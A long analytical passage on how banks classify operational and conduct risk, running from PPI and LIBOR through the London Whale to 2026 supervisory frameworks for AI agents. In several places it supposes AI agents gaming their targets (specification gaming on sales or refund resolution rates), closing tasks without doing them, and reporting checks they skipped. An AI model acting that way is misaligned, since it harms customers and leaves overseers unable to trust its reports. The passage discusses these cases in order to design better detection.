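Jérôme Kerviel broke his bank's rules and hid what he was doing. Much larger losses in the following years came from conduct that earned money for the banks and that many people inside them knew about. According to McConnell's *Behavioral risks at the systemic level*, Deutsche Bank and several other large banks paid more than $200 billion in fines and compensation for misconduct after the 2008 financial crisis. Two British cases of such misconduct are the mis-selling of payment protection insurance and the rigging of LIBOR, an interest rate benchmark.

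### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's loan repayments if the borrower falls ill or loses a job. *Second-Order Effects* explains that customers paid either a monthly premium or a single premium that the lender added to the loan. Some borrowers had good reason to buy it. But McConnell and Blacker's *Systemic operational risk* describes how banks chased sales without checking whether the product suited the customer. Many buyers did not understand the policy or did not need it, and consumer groups complained about this for years.

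Suppose a self-employed plumber borrows £5,000, and the bank adds a £1,000 insurance policy that pays out only to employees who lose their jobs. The bank's records show a signed form, a premium and a sale that counts towards the branch's target. Someone would notice the failure only by comparing the terms of the policy with the customer's occupation.

The banks' trade association challenged the regulator's action on PPI in the High Court and lost in April 2011. The next month the four largest UK banks set aside more than £6 billion for compensation, but this was far too little. MoneySavingExpert (2012) reported that Barclays had set aside £1 billion in 2011, £300 million more in early 2012 and another £700 million that autumn, and that Lloyds' total had reached £4.3 billion.

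The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, reports that firms paid out £38.3 billion in redress between January 2011 and December 2019. Its monthly figures add up to about £6.3 billion for 2012 and £4.4 billion for 2019. Firms received 32.4 million complaints and paid redress in over 80% of those where the customer had held a policy. The FCA describes this as the largest consumer redress exercise in the UK's history.

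### LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, determined payments on loans, mortgages and derivatives around the world. Each day, every bank on a panel submitted an estimate of the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. The US dollar panel had 16 banks, and the published rate was the average of the middle eight submissions. Each submission was a judgement rather than a record of a trade, and the submitter's colleagues could gain or lose money on the result.

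The *Final Notice* (2012) sets out the case against Barclays by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor. It reports that in September 2007 a Barclays submitter said on the telephone that the bank's derivatives traders wanted a high three-month rate, and that about $2 million depended on each basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). If a bank raised its submission by four basis points and stayed among the middle eight, the average would rise by half a basis point, which would have been worth about $1 million to those traders.

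Barclays took its traders' requests into account many times when submitting rates between January 2005 and July 2008. From September 2007 to May 2009 it also submitted rates that were too low, because journalists had treated its high submissions as a sign that it was struggling to borrow. The FSA found a risk that the published rates would be manipulated but did not calculate how far they had moved. It fined Barclays £59.5 million in June 2012, and US authorities imposed another $360 million in penalties (FSA, *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR*).

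Other firms had done the same. The FCA puts total UK fines for rigging LIBOR and its euro counterpart, EURIBOR, at more than £757 million. McConnell's article on LIBOR, which shares the main title *Systemic operational risk* with the one on PPI, rejects the idea that isolated rogue traders were to blame. From inquiries into three banks, he concludes that manipulation was part of business as usual.

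### Why the loss data showed nothing

The Basel table had one row that covered both practices. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, the current chapter on operational risk capital, gives "aggressive sales" and "market manipulation" as examples under "clients, products and business practices". PPI mis-selling fits that row easily, but LIBOR rigging fits less well, because the row's definition covers unintentional or negligent failures and the traders acted on purpose. A bank could also have argued that the rigging was internal fraud.

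But a bank adds an entry to its loss data only when it loses money. Each PPI sale increased the bank's income, and when a rigged rate favoured Barclays, the other party to the contract lost money. Staff who followed the sales procedure had no error to report. If an AI agent met its sales target by specification gaming, its sales would also appear in the accounts as income.

The counting rules can also hide early signs. If a bank overcharges a client and refunds the money in the same accounting period, the current rules do not count the refund as an operational loss. A refund in a later period can count, but only if the event reaches €20,000, and a single PPI refund would usually fall well below that. The Basel Committee tells banks to group losses with a common root cause, so a thousand refunds of £2,000 should become one event of £2 million, but somebody must first decide that the thousand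 sales have the same fault.

Legal disputes add a further delay. The accounting date for a legal loss is the day the bank sets up a reserve for the probable cost, and later additions to it count in the years the bank makes them. Barclays' PPI bill therefore appeared in instalments from 2011 onwards, regardless of when the bank had sold the policies.

*Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) measured these delays in more than 700,000 losses that banks had reported to ORX, an association whose members share loss data. The table gives the average delay in days.

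| Event type | From event to discovery | From discovery to the accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients, products and business practices | 566 | 261 | 827 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | 165 | 448 | 613 |
| Internal fraud | 299 | 149 | 448 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | 254 | 143 | 397 |
| External fraud | 117 | 81 | 199 |
| Damage to physical assets | 60 | 132 | 192 |
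| Business disruption and system failures | 77 | 63 | 139 |
| All losses | 251 | 184 | 435 |

A bank typically learns of a computer failure within three months and of a bad business practice after a year and a half. These averages probably understate the delay, since they leave out anything the banks never discovered. Total losses peaked in 2009 by date of discovery but in 2011 by date of accounting, mainly because of business practices. Single cases can take much longer. At Barclays, more than seven years passed between the first LIBOR requests that the FSA identified and the fine.

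The word "discovery" also fits poorly because people already knew about the conduct. Barclays' submissions were public every day. In December 2007 a submitter told his manager that he was submitting 5.30% for one-month dollars while paying 5.40% in the market, and that the bank was "being dishonest by definition". Barclays already had both rates, but it began spot checks comparing such rates only in May 2010.

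### Capital from a bank's own loss model

The delay also distorted banks' capital. Under Basel II's advanced measurement approach, a bank could calculate its operational risk capital with its own model if its supervisor approved. A common version worked as follows.

1. The bank gathered its past losses and added other banks' losses and its own staff's scenarios.
2. It estimated how many losses to expect in a year.
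3. It estimated how large they would be, using a curve that allowed for rare, very large losses.
4. It combined the two estimates into a range of possible yearly totals and held enough capital for all but the worst year in a thousand.

An invented bank has ten losses a year above €1 million, and this example ignores smaller ones. In the bank's records, losses ten times as large are a hundred times as rare, so it expects a loss above €10 million once in ten years and one above €100 million once in a thousand years. To keep the sums simple, the bank bases its capital on that single once-in-a-thousand-years loss, which gives €100 million.

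Then a court rules against the bank, and it has to set aside €1 billion for policies it sold years ago. Under its own model, a loss that large should happen once in 100,000 years. The bank must now refit the curve to its ten years of losses, which number 101 instead of 100. Maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method that gives every loss the same weight, raises the once-in-a-thousand-years loss to about €180 million, less than a fifth of what the bank has just lost. If an analyst instead makes the curve match one €1 billion loss in ten years, losses a thousand times as large become only a hundred times as rare, and the once-in-a-thousand-years loss becomes €1 trillion.

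Neither answer is useful, and we cannot tell from the data which is closer to the truth. For a real bank, external losses and scenarios would have brought the two answers closer together, but only if they included something like PPI. The estimate was also lowest while the bank was selling the policies and rose after it stopped.

Estimates from real data also differed, though less widely. Aldasoro and colleagues applied two accepted methods to the same ORX data to estimate total losses in the worst year in a thousand. One method gave 5.7% of the banks' gross income and the other gave 11.8%.

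### What replaced the models

The Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the advanced approach in *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016). It had found the models too complex and too varied to compare, and their differing results had weakened confidence in banks' capital ratios. It adopted the change in December 2017, and the new chapter of the Basel rules took effect in January 2023. Practitioners quoted in *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk* called the proposal a "tantrum-like reaction" that the evidence did not support.

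The replacement starts from a bank's size. A measure based on its income and other items in its accounts, the business indicator, is multiplied by 12% for the first €1 billion, 15% for the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% above that. The bank then adjusts the result for its past losses:

capital = size component × ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ size component)^0.8)

The loss component is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over ten years. If this component equals the size component, the multiplier is 1.

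Suppose the invented bank has a business indicator of €2.2 billion and loses €20 million in an average year. Both components come to €300 million, so it needs €300 million of capital. The €1 billion provision raises its average yearly loss to €120 million and its loss component to €1.8 billion. This increases the multiplier to about 1.78 and the capital requirement to about €533 million. The requirement stays higher until the provision drops out of the ten-year window.

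This is far steadier than a choice between €180 million and €1 trillion, and anyone can check it. But the formula counts a loss only once the bank books it, so it too would have missed the PPI losses while banks were still selling the policies. National supervisors may also set the multiplier to 1 for all their banks, which removes any effect of past losses on capital.

One change in the new rules is relevant to classification. Banks must now record what caused each loss, in more detail for larger losses. The Committee's 2008 data collection had no field for causes.

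GlobalCapital's *Just scrap operational risk* objects to using past losses at all. It argues that after its huge fine over business with Sudan, BNP Paribas was probably more careful about Sudan than any other large bank, so the next such fine would more likely fall on another bank. This argument has some force against using past losses to set capital, but less against using them in a risk register, because a bank can learn from another bank's fine if it knows what kind of conduct led to it.

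### Conduct risk becomes a subject of its own

The Basel table kept its seven event types, and regulators dealt with conduct through new institutions and rules for individuals. In July 2012, after the LIBOR scandal, the UK Parliament set up a commission to examine professional standards and culture in banking (UK Parliament, *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good*). The FCA replaced the FSA as conduct regulator in 2013. The main proposals listed in its response to the commission were a regime for senior staff, a set of conduct rules, and changes to pay. Parliament also made it a crime to give false or misleading information in order to set a benchmark.

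The regime for senior staff addressed the unclear responsibility that the FSA had found at Barclays. The FSA asked three managers who was responsible for systems and controls on the desk that submitted LIBOR. Each gave a different answer, and none accepted that he was. For the new regime, the Bank of England adopted the commission's principle that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned".

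Giving conduct an owner clearly improves on that, but it is much less certain that banks now detect bad conduct sooner. A direct test would compare the time from conduct to discovery before and after the reforms, and the published averages do not include that comparison.

Barclays' record shows why regulators wanted rules that covered a whole bank. The FCA (2015) found that failings in its foreign exchange business had continued even though the bank was on notice about LIBOR and the gold benchmark. Barclays had made some improvements after those earlier cases but had not dealt with the root causes in foreign exchange, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA fines Barclays record £284m*. Most of this conduct came before the reforms, so it cannot show whether they worked.

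According to Financial Reporter's *MPs find 'substantial and continuing' mis-selling risks*, a 2016 parliamentary inquiry found that there were no good indicators of how much mis-selling was taking place, and that the Treasury did not know how effective the FCA was at reducing it.

Car loans are a later and less encouraging test of whether misconduct is now detected faster. In March 2026 the FCA announced a compensation scheme for borrowers whose lenders had not properly told them about commission paid to car dealers. According to the FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026), it covers 12.1 million agreements made between April 2007 and November 2024. The FCA expects firms to pay about £7.5 billion in redress, or £9.1 billion including their other costs. The final bill may change because challengers have taken the scheme to the Upper Tribunal. Wraight (2026), in *Tribunal extends motor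 finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*, reports that lenders need not pay until the hearing ends in March 2027. Even so, the practice ran for more than a decade after regulators had made conduct a priority, which is hard to reconcile with much faster detection.

Aldasoro and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. Operational losses were lower where supervision was stronger, and they fell markedly after 2015. But the study's measure of supervision covers things like supervisors' independence and on-site inspections, not conduct rules. Losses for recent years also tend to be understated, because many have not yet been recorded in the accounts.

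### Whether incentives explain it better

A sceptic could argue that these losses had little to do with categories and arose because banks paid people to sell PPI and to make trading profits. The Public Accounts Committee's *Action needed now to protect taxpayers from further mis-selling*, which announced the 2016 inquiry's findings, names firms' cultures and sales incentives as key factors. Aldasoro and colleagues also cite research by Sakalauskaite in which banks began more misconduct when chief executives' bonuses were higher, when growth was strong and when the banks had borrowed heavily.

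The sceptic is largely right about the conduct itself. The table already had a row for aggressive sales, but that did not prevent them. Incentives also affect how a bank judges its risks, because it has little reason to look for danger in something that makes money. Barclays did not consider LIBOR submissions an area of significant risk, and it had no specific controls over them until December 2009.

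Bonuses explain less about the low LIBOR submissions during the financial crisis, because managers ordered those to protect Barclays' reputation. Staff raised concerns with compliance three times in 2007 and 2008. After the submitter's complaint in December 2007, compliance told the FSA that other banks' rates seemed too low, but did not say that Barclays' own rates were wrong. A better risk category would not have helped, because the people involved already had the right information and did not act on it.

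Incentives cannot explain why the loss data did not reveal the mis-selling sooner. A bank that paid no bonuses, and whose staff sold unsuitable policies out of ignorance, would also have recorded no loss until customers began to ask for their money back. To see the problem earlier, the bank would have had to count something other than losses, such as complaints or policies sold to people who could never claim on them.

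## Model risk: from the London Whale to the exclusion of AI agents in 2026

Banks could not detect mis-selling from loss data while the policies were still making money. Model risk management involves looking for faults earlier, by testing models before anyone relies on them. It is also the banking discipline closest to the behavioural failures of AI, because a model can do harm without an attacker if it produces a wrong number that people trust.

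In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A credit score easily fits this definition because it turns a borrower's income, debts and payment history into an estimate such as a 3% chance of default. The guidance traced model risk to errors in the model and to the use of a sound model for something it cannot do, such as scoring self-employed borrowers with a model built on salaried ones.

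The main safeguard was validation, which had three parts. For the credit score, they would work roughly as follows.

1. *Conceptual soundness.* Reviewers ask whether income and debts are sensible predictors, and whether the data behind the model resembles the bank's customers.
2. *Ongoing monitoring.* Staff check that the model still runs correctly and still suits the market, for example after a rise in interest rates.
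3. *Outcomes analysis.* Reviewers compare predictions with results. If 6% of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 3% default, something is wrong.

All three relied on the principle of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could find a model's limits and had the standing to get it changed. A reviewer whom the traders can overrule does not meet that standard, even if the mathematics is good.

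### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, approved a faulty model less than ten months after the guidance came out. The bank's management task force published a report on what happened in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published another, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, in March 2013. The task force was investigating its own employer. The Senate staff, who had the bank's emails and recordings, reached harsher conclusions from much the same facts.

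The loss arose in the Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The portfolio was supposed to protect the bank against a credit crisis. At the start of 2012 managers wanted it to tie up less capital. Selling the positions would have been expensive, so the traders bought others that were meant to offset them. In three months the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. Other traders noticed someone making enormous trades and called him the London Whale.

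The bank limited the office's risk partly through value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. JPMorgan used a 95% level, so a VaR of $95 million meant the bank expected to lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty.

| Date in 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-January | The office exceeds its VaR limit of $95 million and pushes the whole bank over its limit of $125 million |
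| Late January | The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approves a temporary limit of $140 million for the bank |
| 30 January | The bank's Model Review Group approves a new VaR model, which cuts the office's figure for 27 January from $132 million to $66 million |
| 23 March | The head of the office orders the traders to stop |
| 13 April | The bank reports an average VaR of $67 million for the office in the first quarter |
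| 10 May | The bank drops the new model, corrects the average to $129 million and discloses a loss of about $2 billion |
| 13 July | The bank puts the loss at $5.8 billion and restates its first-quarter results |

By the end of the year the loss had reached about $6.2 billion.

The case for a new model was reasonable. The old one handled some of the portfolio's more complex contracts badly, and the people who wanted to replace it believed it overstated the risk. But the analyst who built the replacement had never built a VaR model before, and at the time reported to the trader who had asked for it. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand.

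One of the spreadsheets contained a mistake in a formula. The model used changes in certain rates, including the default rates implied by market prices. The analyst meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum.

Suppose a default rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. The intended calculation divides the change of 0.2 by the average of the two rates, 2.1, which gives a rise of about 9.5%. The spreadsheet divides by their sum, 4.2, which gives about 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every movement looks half as large as it was. If a hypothetical trading desk loses $10 million for each 1% rise in this rate, it would report a loss of about $48 million instead of $95 million. The desk could then double its positions and still report a loss of about $95 million.

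The task force thought this slip had probably halved the measured volatility, but could not tell how much this had lowered the VaR or whether it affected every instrument. It did not conclude that the slip explained why the reported VaR halved. In January, before the approval, the office's staff had already estimated that the new model would cut VaR by 44%. The bank passed this estimate on to the OCC, which did not ask why VaR would fall.

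### What the reviewers knew

JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was independent of the investment office, noticed that the spreadsheets made the calculation error-prone. It approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but nobody checked whether it did. The group also accepted a limited comparison of the model's predictions with actual results after the analyst said there was not enough data for a full one. The task force found that the group had hurried because the office was over its limit and wanted the new model quickly. The bank discovered the faulty formula only after it had stopped using the model.

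SR 11-7 already covered much of this. It called for outcomes analysis and described spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk. JPMorgan had a category for model risk, a team responsible for it and official guidance on what to check, but it lacked a team that would refuse approval while the traders were waiting.

The office also got back under its VaR limit without shrinking its positions. If an AI agent did something similar, it would be a clear case of specification gaming, because the limit existed to restrain the positions and the new model only changed how their risk was measured. The comparison is imperfect because the traders and the analyst seem to have believed in the new model.

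It is less clear how much a correct model would have helped. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory thresholds between January and April 2012, across several measures. One of these, which tracked sensitivity to credit prices, was more than ten times its limit by mid-April. Another implied early in the year that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in twelve months, almost exactly what it did lose, but a senior risk officer dismissed the figure as "garbage". People who ignored those numbers might have ignored an accurate VaR too. But VaR was the figure that reached the chief executive and the bank's shareholders, and the new model lowered it just as the traders began to buy most heavily. The faulty model is therefore a much better explanation of why the chief executive and shareholders had no warning than of why the traders made the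 trades.

### Where JPMorgan recorded the loss

JPMorgan's accounts show the $6.2 billion loss as negative trading revenue. That is accurate, because the bank lost the money when market prices moved against its positions, and the formula did not cause the loss by itself. But someone who read only the accounts would see a bad year for one office and would not learn that a model was involved.

Under the Basel rule for boundary events, at least part of such a loss would count as operational, but the bank would have to choose an event type for it. Errors in a model belong under clients, products and business practices, whereas misoperation of a model belongs under execution, delivery and process management. The traders had also reported values for their positions that were too favourable, which led the bank to cut its first-quarter net income by $459 million, and a deliberate false valuation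 belongs under internal fraud. In September 2013 the bank agreed to pay regulators in the US and UK about $920 million in penalties, which are also operational losses.

One episode could therefore leave entries in three rows of the loss data and a much larger figure in the trading results. A manager who wanted to know what bad models had cost the bank would find the Whale's losses only if they already knew about the episode. The same would apply if an AI agent's mistakes led to trading losses.

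### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which has the same title, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps most of the old structure, including effective challenge and the comparison of predictions with outcomes, but is looser in several respects. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

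The new text also narrows the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods, which excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's VaR model would still qualify because it applied statistical theory, even though it ran on spreadsheets. But the new text no longer mentions spreadsheets as a source of danger, as SR 11-7 did, and refers to them only to exclude simple ones.

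The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies also accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it takes extra care, for instance by limiting the model's use. JPMorgan's traders would have called their need urgent. The agencies also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. The London Whale supports this view, because JPMorgan's reviewers sat in the right place and still gave way.

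The change that matters most for AI is a footnote that excludes agentic AI and generative AI, which produces text, code and other content, from the guidance. The only reason the agencies give is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own "risk management and governance practices should guide" its choice of controls for any system the guidance leaves out. AI agents are therefore still subject to risk management, but not to the one body of guidance that tells a bank how to test whether a system does what it should.

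The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to score each payment for fraud, and an agent that reads the scores and decides which accounts to freeze. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent, even though the agent makes the decisions that customers will complain about.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. An agent often produces actions rather than estimates, so it did not fit the 2011 definition well either. It may respond differently to the same request, and its supplier may update the underlying model without asking the bank, so a validation report from March may be a poor guide to how the agent behaves in June. Applying rules written for credit scores to agents could have produced a lot of paperwork about the wrong things.

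The methods transfer better than this suggests. For the refund agent, reviewers of conceptual soundness would check whether the agent's measure of success, the resolution rate, captures what the bank wants. Outcomes analysis would involve checking a sample of refunds to see whether the customers had been entitled to them. Neither step depends on there being a fraudster, and the second does not rely on the agent's own account of what it did, so it would also help against deceptive behaviour. Monitoring for changed conditions is the natural check for goal misgeneralisation. A bank can still do all of this voluntarily, but the guidance does not call for it, and the security team has no particular reason to think of it.

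The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. They had not issued it by mid-June, according to DefenseStorm (2026), a vendor whose blog advises banks on risk. DefenseStorm tells banks not to wait, because their risk appetite, vendor oversight and documentation rules already apply to AI tools, and they can use voluntary frameworks, including a Treasury-backed one for financial firms.

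The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* identifies the difficulty with that advice. It argues that every existing function, from procurement to internal audit, must now revise its assumptions for machines that act without being asked. It also asks whether a bank could name the one person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes without making a phone call first. If six functions share the job, a bank may well end up with the confusion over responsibility that the FSA found at Barclays.

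### The examiners' guides

State regulators moved before the federal agencies did. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released an "AI Supervisory Framework" for examiners of state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, as Targeted News Service reported. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), and the framework gives their examiners questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers to apply. The framework covers generative AI, and *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) contrasts this with the federal guidance on model risk.

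A week later, state attorneys general pressed Congress to act. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) notes that they wanted the opposite of what the federal banking agencies had done that year, which was to exclude agentic AI from their guidance.

The OCC published its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November. It is meant mainly for generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance had left out. The title comes from an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence, so "super intelligence", or SI, covers ordinary AI systems as well as more advanced ones. The OCC wrote the framework with the help of an AI system, and a person reviewed and approved the text.

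The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six "pillars". Human review and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | What it deals with | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | How to prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Human review; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
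| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human review; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

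This view of AI is much wider than a cybersecurity register's. Cybersecurity is one of sixteen components, and the OCC puts unsafe actions under Control whether or not an attacker is involved, so the scheme clearly covers an agent that deletes loan records using valid access.

Wrong goals and deception are harder to place among the sixteen components, none of which is named after either. The nearest heading for a wrong goal is Purpose. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a bank may write down what an agent is for, what data and systems it can reach, which actions it could take, and when a person must step in. The refund agent could comply with such a document as easily as with a cap on each refund. A statement of purpose is much better at exposing an agent that leaves its task than a task that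 was badly chosen.

Performance monitoring could catch the refund agent, depending on what the bank measures. If the dashboard shows only the resolution rate, the agent will appear to perform well. Under the OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster describes it, monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

Deceptive behaviour affects several components, because human review, monitoring and audit all depend on records of what the agent did. A reviewer who reads only the agent's report will approve a check that the agent claimed to have done but skipped. Testing and independent challenge would help if the tester compared the report with an independent source, much as Société Générale exposed Kerviel by checking with another bank.

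Under the framework's cybersecurity component, a bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its "attack surface", the set of points at which an intruder could get in. Broad permissions are just as dangerous when the agent misuses them on its own, and the framework allows for this by also making the scope of permissions a factor in risk classification. A bank that hands the whole subject to its security team may read only about the risk from intruders.

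### Tiers by consequence, and no separate category

The framework offers an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers, and a table with an example of an AI-specific risk for each component. The tiers depend on what could go wrong and how much the bank has delegated, not on how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says that a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Other factors include how a decision would affect customers, whether the bank could reverse it, and how closely people monitor the AI.

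Rating by consequence helps here because the refund agent's tier does not depend on why it overpays. A bank that would never have thought of the bad target may still give the agent a spending limit and a human reviewer. But the tier does not show which fault to look for, so someone still has to write down a cause.

The state guide and the OCC's framework both give examiners risk tiers, and both cover generative AI. The OCC's framework applies only to banks the OCC supervises, whereas all three federal agencies signed the April exclusion. Banks also do not have to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). They may do so anyway, because banks usually follow such documents closely, as Schroeder (2026) reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*.

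The framework brings back model risk management as one component, but applies it less strictly. Some of its principles "may be instructive", in Morrison Foerster's summary, and a bank can adjust how often and how independently it tests an agent to suit the stakes and how quickly the agent changes. This is a sensible response to the objection that agents change too fast for the old rules, but it also leaves the bank to decide how much independence is enough, which is the judgement JPMorgan got wrong.

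The OCC's most important decision for a risk register is that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. It reasons that AI creates or changes risks within existing categories, such as credit, compliance and operational risk, and that banks should manage it there. This approach is attractive because it can leave the refund agent's risk with the department that sets the agent's target.

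The OCC states that it does not imply any requirement to add up AI risk across the bank. But for ordinary models, the April guidance describes assessing model risk in aggregate as sound practice, because several models may share an assumption or a source of data and fail together. Agents have the same weakness, perhaps more acutely, since many of a bank's agents may run on one supplier's model. If that model tends to close tasks without doing them, the customer-service department may record unhappy customers, the finance department unreconciled accounts and the lending department missing documents. Because each department would record a small problem in a familiar row of its risk register, the bank could miss the common cause.

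The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics describes a comparable error before the 2008 crisis, when markets and regulators treated everything rated AAA as equally safe, from sound corporate debt to the top slice of a pool of repackaged risky loans. "Processing error" could become a similar label for agents, too broad to show differences between the losses it covers. Under the OCC's framework, a bank's internal reports may include AI incidents and the bank's reliance on particular suppliers. A bank could therefore keep the existing categories and add a field that marks every loss in which an agent took part, though the framework does not require it to.

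## How cyber risk became a category of its own and AI was filed under it

Banks had already asked whether cyber risk, as a new kind of risk, needed its own category. The Basel table puts hacks and system crashes in different rows, so it gives no total for cyber losses.

In *Cyber Risk Definition and Classification for Financial Risk Management* (2020), Curti, Gerlach and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and New York matched cyber incidents to the Basel event types and needed four of the seven. A loss counts as external fraud if an outsider steals a bank's data, internal fraud if an employee steals it, business disruption if a software failure destroys it, and execution, delivery and process management if a clerk loses it by mistake. They also noted that nobody had consistent and comprehensive data on cyber losses in finance.

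They proposed a separate record for each cyber loss, with fields for its consequence, cause, intent, origin and Basel event type. One attack could produce several entries with a shared reference number, so a bank could add the stolen money to the cost of the outage.

This solves the problem of scattered rows, but it suits attacks much better than accidents. The cause field lists only methods of attack, such as phishing and malware, and staff should enter "not applicable" for an unintentional incident. Staff recording the refund agent's losses could not enter the agent's badly chosen measure of success as the cause. They would also struggle to record the consequence, because the scheme lists lost money only as "theft of funds", under intentional incidents.

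### A heading for cyber risk

ORX, the loss-data association, had started work on the same problem two years earlier. It surveyed 44 of the world's largest financial firms and found, in *Developing an industry risk taxonomy*, that 90% already used more than the Basel event types. The firms that had moved furthest from Basel typically had about twice as many top-level categories. Luke Carrivick, ORX's head of research, said one reason was that sorting by event "fails to precisely capture" some critical concerns, such as cyber. He was quoted by Oliver Wyman, a consulting firm that worked with ORX on a common replacement for the Basel types.

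ORX's 2018 list had 15 top-level risks, including "Information security (including cyber)". ORX published its reference taxonomy for event types in 2019 and has since been building it into the system through which members report their losses. Change on this scale is expensive because a firm's reports, software and committees may all depend on its categories. Cyber risk got its own heading because many large firms had already decided that adding one was worth the expense.

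The 2018 list had separate headings for technology, models, conduct and transaction processing, so not every failure involving a computer fell under information security. A bank could reasonably file the refund agent under any of the first four, and information security would be an odd choice because nobody broke in. ORX listed causes separately from events but named only four: people, process, technology and external events. A manager would learn very little about a badly chosen target from "technology" or "process".

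Banks that report to ORX's specialised cyber service give more detail, mostly about attackers. ORX's *Cyber Operational Risk Reporting Standards* include data categories for threat actors, types of attack and failed controls. Only the category for failed controls would be much use for recording a failure by an AI agent that nobody had attacked.

### Where European rules would put an AI agent's failure

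Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and other financial firms to record all incidents involving information and communication technology (ICT) and to report the major ones to their supervisors. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed rules for EU banks, summarises these duties in its *Final Report on the Mandates in the Operational Risk Loss Group* (2025). A firm reporting a major incident chooses one or more of six types: cybersecurity-related, process failure, system failure, external event, payment-related, or other.

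DORA defines a cyber-attack as a malicious act by a "threat actor", so an agent's own mistake would not normally count as one. A bank could still report the mistake as a process failure. But the mistake might not count as an incident at all, because DORA's definition requires an event that compromises the security of networks and information systems. Deleting a customer database would clearly qualify, but paying too many refunds through systems that are working normally might not.

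The EBA's report also contains a new taxonomy for operational losses, which the EBA sent to the European Commission for approval. The taxonomy keeps the seven Basel event types and divides them into 26 categories. The EU has chosen to leave past losses out of its capital formula, so the taxonomy matters mainly for what banks and supervisors can learn from it about banks' losses.

An earlier draft of the EBA's taxonomy had a category for cyber-attacks under external fraud. Some respondents to the consultation said that losses from attacks would be difficult to separate from losses from system failures, and suggested a flag instead. The EBA agreed and removed the category, because cyber losses can fall under many event types. A bank now files each loss under one category and adds every flag that applies. One flag is for losses from cyber-attacks and another is for other ICT losses. ORX's *EBA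 finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025) reports that ORX is adding a cyber flag to its own loss data too.

AI appears in only one of the 26 categories, model methodology, which covers errors in a model's design, formulas and assumptions. The EBA writes that an error due to AI "could fall under the scope of model risk" if the AI is a component of the model. A bank would find it hard to choose a category for the refund agent under these rules.

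- If it files the losses under processing and execution failures, next to mistyped orders, it may not add the model risk flag. The EBA reserves that flag for the two model categories and some losses from data management.
- If it files them under model methodology, it must add the model risk flag. It must also add the flag for legal risk from misconduct, which automatically applies to everything in that category.

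The loss would not get the cyber flag in either case, because there was no attack. It might get the flag for other ICT losses, and the third-party flag if a supplier's model was at fault. A supervisor would see either a processing error or a modelling error marked as misconduct, with nothing in the entry to show that an AI agent had been involved.

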